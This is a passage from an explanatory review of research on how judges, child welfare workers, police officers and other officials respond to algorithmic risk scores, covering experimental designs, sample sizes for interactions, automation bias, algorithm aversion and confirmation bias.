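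This design uses Hale's age as a substitute for participants' beliefs about young men, so it doesn't measure those beliefs directly. Two extra versions without a score would show how participants rate the younger and older Hale unaided. Varying age and score independently can also produce odd cases, such as a 46-year-old with a spotless record and a "high" score. Participants may doubt the tool when they see that combination, and they would then appear to be using the score differently because of his age.

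One advantage of vignettes, or invented cases, is that real judges will answer them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judges, describes a 2001 bail experiment in which a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A later study found the same pattern in the records of two British courts, so answers to invented cases can resemble decisions in real ones.

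Race is harder to study this way, because participants may guess the purpose and answer as they think they should. Surveys that ask people about their own prejudices have the same weakness, and *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) points out that they also alert people that they are being evaluated. Giving each participant only one version of a case helps, because nobody can then compare a black and a white defendant with identical files. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), an experiment on how the presentation of a defendant's race affects lay predictions, notes that earlier studies had disagreed about whether race made a difference. Self-reports can be wrong even on a harmless subject. Participants in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues thought they had changed about a third of their yes-or-no answers after seeing the tool's estimate, more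 than three times the share they had actually changed.

Researchers study algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice, by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. All participants read that Hale's risk is 60 percent, but half read that a computer program produced the figure and half read that an experienced pretrial officer did. Because the figure is the same, any difference in how much weight participants give it must come from the label. That difference may not be aversion, though, because participants who assume that the officer met Hale have a sensible reason to give the officer's figure more weight.

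Researchers can also test for automation bias by adding evidence that contradicts the score. For example, Hale's file might show that he missed his court date because he was in hospital. A participant who still agrees with a "high" score may have overlooked the hospital record, or may have considered it and found it weak. To help separate these explanations, the experiment also needs participants who see the record without a score and participants who see neither. If the record lowers risk estimates by 15 points without a score and by 3 points with one, the score probably made people pay less attention to the record. The comparison works best if the two groups that don't see the record give similar estimates, because the same evidence should move a belief near 50 percent by more points than a belief near 90 percent.

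### Why interactions need large samples

Suppose participants in the Hale experiment put the 26-year-old's risk at 40 percent when his score is "low" and 70 percent when it is "high", and the 46-year-old's at 35 and 45 percent. The "high" score raises their estimate by 30 percentage points for the younger Hale and 10 for the older one. The average of these two increases, 20 points, is the score's main effect. The interaction is the difference between them, also 20 points, and it measures how much more the score raises the estimate when Hale is younger.

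An interaction is harder to estimate than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences. If the researchers divide *N* people equally among the four versions, the main effect compares two halves of the sample, while the interaction combines four quarters, each with its own chance error. With a standard deviation of *σ* in people's answers, the standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error, are

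main effect: 2*σ* ÷ √*N*

interaction: 4*σ* ÷ √*N*

With 400 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2 points for the main effect and 4 points for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 2 points would require 1,600 people, four times as many.

Most interactions are probably smaller than that. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) offers a reasonable guess that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, as when a score adds 25 points for one group and 15 for another. Measuring the interaction with the same relative precision then takes 6,400 people. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half its size. Experiments that do detect the interaction overstate it more than threefold on average.

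The factor of 16 depends on that guess. If the score added 40 points for the younger Hale and nothing for the older one, the interaction would be twice the main effect, and 400 people would be enough for both. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, distinguishes twelve shapes of interaction for this reason.

Green and Chen reported that scores raised participants' estimates more strongly for black defendants than for white ones, whereas Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in influence, whether they compared each person's two answers or the averages with and without the tool. Fogliato and colleagues counted a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times, so they could easily have missed a modest one. They also treated all the answers from one participant as independent, which makes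 the data look more informative than they are. Unlike Green and Chen's tool, theirs included race as an input, because versions without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to black ones.

### From lay predictions to judges' decisions

About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried Fogliato and colleagues' survey failed a check of whether they were reading the descriptions. The rest typically spent about 10 seconds on each assessment. Dropping the fastest answers didn't change the main results, but judges usually have more time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in these experiments get a few relevant facts in the same form every time, while a judge also has to consider police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. Some experiments also tell people after every prediction whether they were right, which courts can't do.

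Fogliato and colleagues suspect that judges would revise their risk estimates much as lay people do. They see a bigger problem in treating predictions of risk as sentencing decisions. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines give every offence a gravity score. Among people with similar criminal records, each step up this scale raised the odds of incarceration by 63 percent, but raised the odds that a lay participant would predict a new arrest by only 5 percent. Judges incarcerated 68 percent of people convicted of drug felonies and 21 percent of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at similar rates (47 and 45 percent). A risk score could therefore greatly change a judge's estimate of risk without changing the sentence.

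### Withholding scores in real cases

The Dane County trial of the PSA tested a score's effect on real decisions by withholding it at random. As Imai and colleagues describe, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group. Staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's criminal history and age. Otherwise, they withheld it. Researchers could therefore compare the judge's decisions with and without the printout for defendants who had the same score.

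Comparing cases with and without the printout measures the effect of the whole printout, so it cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the recommendation. It also doesn't show what the judge thought before reading the printout. Researchers can look for interactions by comparing the effect across kinds of defendants, but the groups quickly become small. The first year of data had 1,891 cases, of which only 154 involved non-white women, 73 with the printout and 81 without. Only one judge took part, so the trial cannot show how judges with different beliefs would respond.

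### When the trial changes the judge

The usual analysis of such a trial assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In their model, a judge has a decision in mind for each defendant. If the recommendation differs, the judge follows it with a certain probability, called responsiveness. Earlier researchers had mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge, but Raji and Liu let it depend on the cases the judge has already seen, which the experimenter partly controls.

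They consider three ways this could happen. In the exposure model, judges who rarely get a score stick to their usual routine, and they become more responsive as a larger share of their cases comes with one:

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × share of past cases with a score

Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, and that always following the recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 20 percentage points. In a trial like Dane County's, where half of the cases have scores, the judge's responsiveness settles at 0.5 and the measured effect is 10 points. If the court then uses the tool in every case, responsiveness rises to 0.8 and the effect to 16 points, so the trial underestimates the effect of adoption.

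The capacity model gives the opposite result. In this model, a judge can act on only a limited number of warnings and becomes less responsive as more cases come with a "high risk" score. Suppose responsiveness starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.4 times the share of all past cases with a high score, and that half of all scores are high. During the trial, a quarter of cases come with a high score, so responsiveness is 0.4 and the effect is 8 points. After adoption, half of cases do, so responsiveness falls to 0.3 and the effect to 6 points.

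In the third model, judges lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes. This model fits bail courts less well, as Raji and Liu acknowledge, because a judge may not learn what happened to one defendant before deciding about the next, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

All three models violate the assumption that cases are independent. Imai and colleagues had tested whether one case affected another and found no effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test compared different orders of cases, but about half the cases had scores in every order, so it could not detect an effect that depends on the share of cases with scores.

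They suggest assigning judges at random as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. To find out how much this might matter, they used the Dane County data to simulate extra judges. They compared two judges who each saw scores in half of their cases with a pair in which one judge always saw scores and the other never did. In the exposure model, switching to the second pair changed the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. There were 154 non-white women, so a tenfold change may involve few decisions. The simulation also treated the real judge's decisions as if they had been made without scores, although the judge had seen the PSA in about half of those cases.

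Nobody has observed real judges changing in these ways during an experiment. On capacity, Raji and Liu note that some experiments found the opposite, with overloaded people relying more on recommendations. Their calculations also assume that the two judges are otherwise identical, but the New York study by Oren and Topaz found that even a judge's earlier career was associated with a difference in detention rates. With only two judges, a difference in severity could be mistaken for an effect of the score, so an experiment that assigns judges at random needs many of them.

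### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Where no experiment exists, researchers can compare people just above and just below a cut-off. A Kentucky defendant with 13 points poses nearly the same risk as one with 14, but before July 2013 a score of 13 counted as moderate risk and a score of 14 did not. If judges treated the two defendants very differently, the reason was probably the cut-off. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and Stevenson and Doleac used it around Virginia's cut-off for a low score.

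A fourteenth risk point moved a Kentucky defendant out of the moderate risk level. After a law took effect in June 2011, it also meant the defendant was no longer recommended for release without money bail. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the level, Albright compared the gap in release rates between 13-point and 14-point defendants before and after the law. For example, if judges released 13-point defendants without money bail 10 percentage points more often than 14-point defendants before the law, and 25 percentage points more often after it, the recommendation would account for 15 percentage points of the later gap.

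The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change might have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To check this, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Comparing the jumps there before and after the law implied that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the upper cut-off. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without being told. Release without money bail rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points.

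A cut-off can substitute for a randomized trial only if nobody can choose which side of it a defendant falls on. In Kentucky, an officer who felt sorry for a defendant with 14 points could have kept phoning until enough people confirmed the defendant's address, and so lowered the total to 12. Defendants just below the cut-off would then include more who had made a good impression, and judges might have released them whatever their score.

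Comparing cases just above and just below a score cut-off shows how judges respond to a different risk level or recommendation when the risk is almost the same, but not what they believed about the defendant. Researchers can check whether decisions change more at the cut-off for young defendants than for older ones, but they have to estimate this interaction from the small share of cases near the cut-off.

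### Comparing periods before and after adoption

Many courts start using a risk score for all defendants on the same day, so researchers have to compare cases from before and after that day. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county began its risk assessment policy. The short gap makes it less likely that the defendants or judges had changed, but it doesn't rule out the effect of something else that changed on the same day.

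Kentucky's 2011 law ran to about 150 pages and, among other things, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Some people charged with minor offences may therefore have stopped appearing in the bail records. A simple before-and-after comparison would then have made judges look harsher than they were, because the remaining defendants faced more serious charges. Albright excluded those offences, then compared the change for low and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who didn't. This method, called differences-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general shift towards leniency, but not the effect of a change that influenced only one group.

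Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies. The review found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak and judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Defendants whose outcomes are missing

Researchers can measure how much judges use risk scores without knowing what defendants went on to do. They need that information only to find out whether a judge was right to follow or override a score. Court records provide it only for defendants the judge released, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

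Green and Chen included only released defendants in their experiment so that they could pay participants for accuracy. Their participants never saw defendants whom judges had considered too risky to release, or who couldn't pay their bail. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned people for reasons the tool couldn't take into account, such as a threat to a witness, this assumption would make release look safer than it is.

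Differences between judges provide a better estimate. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, and 20 of them are rearrested. A strict judge releases 60, and 8 are rearrested. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, the 30 extra defendants account for 12 rearrests, a rate of 40 percent. That rate is an estimate for people the strict judge jailed, based on similar people the lenient judge released. The estimate fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, because the lenient judge may then jail some of the people the strict one would release.

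The 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed can't be compared with anyone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with such defendants in a 2018 study of bail. Kleinberg's team repeated its calculations under different assumptions about how much judges knew that wasn't in the records, and checked whether the conclusions still held.

Sentencing records have less of this problem, since most people eventually leave prison. The Pennsylvania data that Fogliato and colleagues used cover the three years after each person's release or the start of their supervision in the community. But people who had been in prison were older by then, and prison may have changed their risk, so their records don't show what they would have done if the judge had not sent them there.

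## Deference to the score over one's own judgment

Much of the early research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid too readily, involved flying. In a 1990s study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios that gave them opportunities to rely on the automation when they shouldn't. The researchers described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

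Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information. A judge would make an omission error if she saw a "low" score and therefore skimmed past a threat to a witness in the police report. She would make a commission error if a clerk's mistake had turned a "low" score into a "high" one and she set bail even though the papers in front of her showed the mistake.

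To avoid a commission error, a judge needs something to check the score against. The printout in Dane County included the defendant's criminal history, so the judge there could have spotted a wrong count of convictions. Kentucky judges heard the risk level without the points behind it, so they couldn't have noticed a mistake in an officer's addition.

### Students at a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors among 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges, and they had to press a button whenever certain events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another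 six.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. The aid raised their success rate from about 82 to 94 percent when it was right, and lowered it from 99 to 47 percent when it was wrong. These figures imply that an aid wrong about a fifth of the time would have done as much harm as good, if the students had relied on it to the same extent. Risk tools are wrong more often than that. But the students could check the right answer on a gauge, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will miss court, so an inaccurate tool may still be better than the judge's own guess.

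In a second experiment with 144 students, some worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

### Belief in the machine and saved effort

Researchers have proposed two main causes of automation bias. People may believe the machine is better than they are, or they may want to avoid the effort of checking. Skitka's questionnaires partly support both explanations. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, and so did students who said it let them hand over responsibility. But the students answered after the task, and those who had followed the aid closely might have called it helpful because they had followed it.

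Other explanations fit less well. On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time, so they had not overrated it. Students with the aid also reported working as hard as students without it, and they were no better at following the target with the joystick.

The cause of over-reliance matters for courts, because learning how often a tool is wrong may change the mind of a judge who overrates it but may not help a judge who is short of time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. If the same is true of judges, automation bias is more likely in Kentucky's phone calls, which last a few minutes, than in a long sentencing hearing.

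### Anchoring and justified reliance

Anchoring can pull a person's estimate towards a number even when the person has no reason to trust it, and this happens to lawyers too. In one experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals threw dice that the researchers had loaded to determine the sentence a prosecutor would demand for a shoplifter, and then chose a sentence themselves. Participants who threw low numbers gave an average of about five months, and those who threw high numbers gave about eight.

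Nobody in that experiment could have thought dice were a good guide to punishment, so a belief that the source was superior can't explain the result. If researchers raise a risk score and judges' estimates rise too, the cause could therefore be anchoring, automation bias or a reasonable response to evidence. One way to tell these apart would be to give some judges the same number from an obviously random source.

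A risk score may also anchor a judge's estimate of risk more than it anchors the sentence. The prosecutor's demand and the sentence were both in months, but a risk score is a percentage or a category that the judge has to translate into a punishment. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises an analysis that found demands had somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. A lower figure from the other side only partly offset the first number.

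Following a score can also be sensible. Suppose a tool predicts correctly in 68 cases out of 100 and a judge working alone does so in 60. If she always follows the tool, she makes 32 mistakes instead of 40. Someone who looked only at those 32 cases would conclude that she was gullible. A mistake would count as automation bias only if she had, or could easily have found, good evidence against the score.

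### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion, or trusting a tool too little, is the opposite mistake. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise two well-known, contrasting findings. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than the human alternative. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that lay people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when equivalent advice came from a person. Experiments in the Netherlands did not find that people deferred more to algorithms than to human experts.

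De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task helps explain the disagreement. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, such as deciding whether an engine is on fire, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts, where every predictor will sometimes be wrong. Predicting a missed court date is a forecast, so by this account judges should be more prone to algorithm aversion than pilots.

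Judges can also see only one kind of mistake. They may hear about a released defendant's new arrest, but they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done. If aversion comes from seeing mistakes, judges should lose confidence in low scores faster than in high ones. The tool's influence would then become harsher over time, even if its errors were balanced.

### Lay people and bail cases

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found little deference among lay people. Their 103 American participants, most of whom had served on a jury, read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the program was right 68 percent of the time.

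Participants at first disagreed with the program's prediction in 1,458 of 5,150 answers, and they switched to it in 340 of those cases, less than a quarter. In another 50 cases they switched away from it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, but it would have reached 68 percent if they had copied the program every time.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that the program had more influence when it predicted no new crime, since 260 of the 390 changes were in that direction. But participants initially disagreed with the program much more often when it predicted no new crime (1,149 times) than when it predicted one (309 times). Its advice reduced the first group of disagreements by 18 percent and the second by 26 percent. So participants who disagreed with the program deferred to it more readily when it predicted a new crime.

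In a second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. The feedback made no detectable difference to how often they followed the program, even when most of its early predictions were wrong. Dietvorst's result suggests that participants would lose confidence in the program in that situation, but each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. In a third study, paying participants to follow the advice made them more responsive to it, but paying them for correct predictions did not.

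All of these participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the program's prediction. That makes the experiments a poor test of automation bias, because participants couldn't use the program to avoid thinking about the case, as a judge could after hearing the risk level in the first few seconds of a call.

### Child welfare staff with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to a real test because it gave experienced staff wrong scores in actual cases. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to override the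 label.

The fault caused the tool to treat some facts about families as zero. Most of the resulting scores were only slightly wrong, but some cases gained or lost the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions made up to the end of 2017. They left out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers paid attention to the tool. After it arrived, the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among families whose correct score called for the label. Workers also resisted the tool. They investigated 66 percent of all labelled cases and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake, so the rate for correctly labelled cases must have been above 66 percent.

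The gap shows that workers treated wrong labels differently from right ones. It's harder to say how much of the 57 percent was due to deference. Some families with a wrong label still had fairly high correct scores, and workers would have investigated many of them anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't recreate the fault for the months before the tool, so they had no baseline for these cases.

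When scores were too low, workers mostly avoided omission errors. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate, whatever score the tool displayed. Workers also seem to have had good reasons for these decisions, since more than half of the investigated families in the 11 to 15 range with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

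Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, they investigated these cases noticeably less often than correctly scored ones. Lower down, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases correctly given the same score, as one would expect if they accepted the scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could open the county's records and see the correct facts, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't vary either condition. People who start the job with the tool in place may never learn to read the records as skillfully. If so, automation bias would become more common as experienced workers leave.

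### Admissions officers with one of two scores

Software faults cause only a minority of wrong scores. Two competent teams can build equally accurate tools that give the same person different scores, without either score being simply a mistake. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions season to test whether such differences affect decisions.

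The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. One model learned from a single year of applications and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, to show the admissions officers. The officers didn't know which model had produced it.

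If the officers had deferred to the scores, applicants would have been admitted more often when the higher of their two scores was shown. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't consistently lead to larger effects.

Lee and colleagues think their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an increase of one point would improve their chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers follow the score mechanically, but the score could still influence them enough to matter to an applicant.

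It also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores. Every applicant had a score, so there was no comparison with decisions made without one. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The university had introduced the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and attached no recommendation to them. In Allegheny County, the highest scores required a particular action, and staff had to persuade a supervisor if they wanted to do something else. That may be why the tool changed decisions more there, though the two workplaces differ in many other ways.

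### How much of the evidence comes from judges

Almost all the evidence for the claim that judges defer to risk scores against their own judgment comes from studies of people who are not judges. Most of the experiments recruited lay people online, as Fogliato and colleagues point out. The dice experiments used legal professionals, but the cases were invented and the numbers were not risk scores.

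The closest study of real judges, Bushway, Owens and Piehl's *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), is about recommended sentences. It examines Maryland cases in which a mistake on the sentencing worksheet produced the wrong recommendation. For example, two men with the same record might commit the same robbery. The guidelines recommend four to eight years for both, but an error on one worksheet reduces the range to three to six. If judges regularly give shorter sentences when an error lowers the range, and the errors are unrelated to what the judges wanted, the recommendation itself must be affecting them.

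Bushway and colleagues found that wrong recommendations affected sentences for violent and drug crimes, although Maryland's guidelines are only advisory. For violent crimes, judges readily followed recommendations that were too low but discounted those that were too high. They did not show this asymmetry for property and drug crimes, which are simpler and more common. The mistakes probably had little effect on the time people served, because parole boards offset much of the guidelines' influence.

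Neither anchoring nor automation bias explains this asymmetry by itself, since both should raise sentences as well as lower them. The judges seem to have had their own view of what a violent offence deserved, and to have accepted errors more readily when they were lenient. Maryland's recommendations are also not predictions. People filled in the worksheets by hand, and a judge might follow the result out of respect for the guidelines, or to avoid blame, without believing it was more accurate than her own judgment.

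Research on risk scores in court has measured how much they change decisions, not whether judges follow them when they are wrong. Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation had a large effect near the cut-off, but a judge who released a defendant with 13 points was not ignoring evidence against the score. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in Dane County. That makes blind deference unlikely there, but the trial involved only one judge.

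Researchers could test deference directly by giving judges wrong scores at random and recording how often they noticed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such a trial unethical in child welfare, and the same objection applies when someone's liberty is at stake. The admissions experiment avoided much of this problem because neither of its two models was known to be worse. A court choosing between two equally accurate risk tools could run a similar experiment to measure how often a defendant's release depends on which tool's score the judge sees.

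## Accepting the score when it agrees with a first judgment

Officials who don't defer to every score may still follow scores selectively, accepting the ones that match what they already think. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief and discount information that doesn't. Rabin and Schrag modelled how this bias can strengthen a belief over many signals, but it can also affect a single case, when an official forms a view before seeing the score.

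Researchers measure the effect by whether an official accepts the advice, rates it as trustworthy or becomes more confident in the decision, and these three measures are easy to confuse. Suppose a judge reads the police report on Daniel Hale, decides to release him, and then learns that the tool recommends release. She releases him, calls the tool reliable and feels surer than before. Her acceptance isn't evidence that the tool influenced her decision, because she would have released him anyway. A judge who never read the tool's recommendations would also appear to accept every one that matched her decisions. To show that matching advice changes decisions, researchers need to know what people decide without it.

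In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 American doctors about a hypothetical diagnostic aid. Doctors who had experience with AI were more likely to say that the aid had made them confident in their decision, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy.

### Dutch police officers

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented crimes, which were a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, officers saw a map with two places where they could intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, and the officers chose where to go. The researchers had already interviewed other officers about which place they would expect the suspects to pass. The robbers, for example, had fled in a fast car, and the interviewed officers said that such suspects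 nearly always take the motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the place that matched the interviewed officers' judgment or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI gave no reason, trust averaged 5.26 for recommendations that matched the officer's first judgment and 4.73 for those that conflicted with it. When the AI gave a reason, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Overall, officers trusted conflicting recommendations about 0.4 points less, and the reasons made no detectable difference. Conflicting recommendations still averaged above the midpoint of 4, so officers did not reject them outright.

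The questionnaire may have produced part of the gap. One of its five items asked whether officers trusted that the AI had given a correct recommendation. An officer who is sure the robbers are on the motorway can hardly say yes when the AI recommends the other location, even if he generally trusts the system.

Trust was only weakly linked to whether officers followed a recommendation. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27 percent higher odds of following it, and the true increase could be close to zero. On this estimate, if trust differs by 0.4 points, the share of officers who follow the advice differs by only about 2 percentage points. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" matching recommendations, but they did not report how often officers followed matching and non-matching recommendations.

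The experiment in Selten's (2021) thesis, *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, also had a baseline group of officers who saw no recommendation. Across the three crimes, officers with matching advice chose the expected place more often than officers without advice, while conflicting advice had no detectable effect. Matching advice therefore seems to have led some officers to choose the expected place when they otherwise wouldn't have. For the stabbing, however, only 8 percent of officers without advice chose the less obvious place, and significantly more did so when the AI recommended it without giving a reason. Matching advice also raised trust, but officers' ratings of how certain they were of their choice didn't differ detectably between the groups.

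Officers who received advice did not have to state their own choice first. For the burglary, those without advice split evenly between the two places, so officers had no shared judgment for the AI's advice to match. An officer who privately preferred the less obvious place would have agreed with advice that the researchers counted as conflicting. Misclassifying such officers probably made the effect of agreement look smaller than it was.

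### People who diagnose first

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students read about an invented patient and made a preliminary diagnosis. They then saw a mock AI system's triage recommendation on the care the patient needed. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it didn't match.

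In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 lay people to read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, participants chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard an AI recommendation, and then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance. Each participant heard four that confirmed their first choice and four that contradicted it, in random order of assignment, so the AI's agreement did not depend on whether the participant was right. The researchers also varied whether the voice sounded human or mechanical, which made no detectable difference to the results.

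Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. Contradiction had a large effect, which doesn't suggest that people were clinging to their first judgment. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that simple deference to the AI would produce the same pattern. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. Participants also took longer to decide after a contradiction, an average of 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7 after agreement, but anyone considering a different answer needs more time.

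The confidence result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who switched diagnoses were rating their confidence in a different answer the second time. Suppose a participant is 60 percent sure of one diagnosis and gives the other two 20 percent each. She expects the AI to be right 70 percent of the time and to divide its mistakes evenly between the wrong answers. If the AI gives the same diagnosis, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to about 88 percent. If it gives one of the others, her confidence in her original diagnosis falls to 35 percent and her confidence in the AI's rises to 54 percent, so she should switch. Her confidence in her chosen answer therefore rises by 28 points after agreement and falls by only 6 after disagreement, even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly in both cases.

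Participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence, still much less than people gained from agreement. That fits confirmation bias better. But this group excludes the participants who were persuaded to switch, so it may have consisted of those who trusted the AI least from the start. The researchers didn't measure how much each person trusted the AI in general.

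The age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues avoids the problem of switching, because it asked people about the same proposition before and after the advice. They revised their judgments mainly when the AI disagreed with them, which is the reverse of the pattern in the self-diagnosis experiment.

Advice that sounds right may also be more persuasive, whoever gives it. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, describes a study of health advice in which trust often depended more on how intuitive the advice was than on whether it came from a nurse or an AI.

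### What caseworkers say when the score disagrees

These experiments used invented cases, but Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed officials' discussions of real ones in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. These teams were supposed to review the family's history and the new report, reach an initial view, and only then open the score.

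When the score matched their view, workers said so and moved on. One said that a low score after a decision not to investigate "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone criticising a score that agreed with the team.

Workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One team was unsure about a complicated report and found that its score of 8 didn't help. A worker on another case called a 12 "a very neutral number". Disregarding these scores was partly reasonable, because the scale sorts children into twenty groups by predicted risk, so a middling score describes a fairly typical case and should rarely change a decision. But workers never discussed the predicted removal rate, which the screen also showed for each score. A score of 8 meant a risk of removal of less than 5 percent, and even a 20 meant only 35 percent, so a worker who read 12 out of 20 as an even chance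 would have greatly overestimated the risk.

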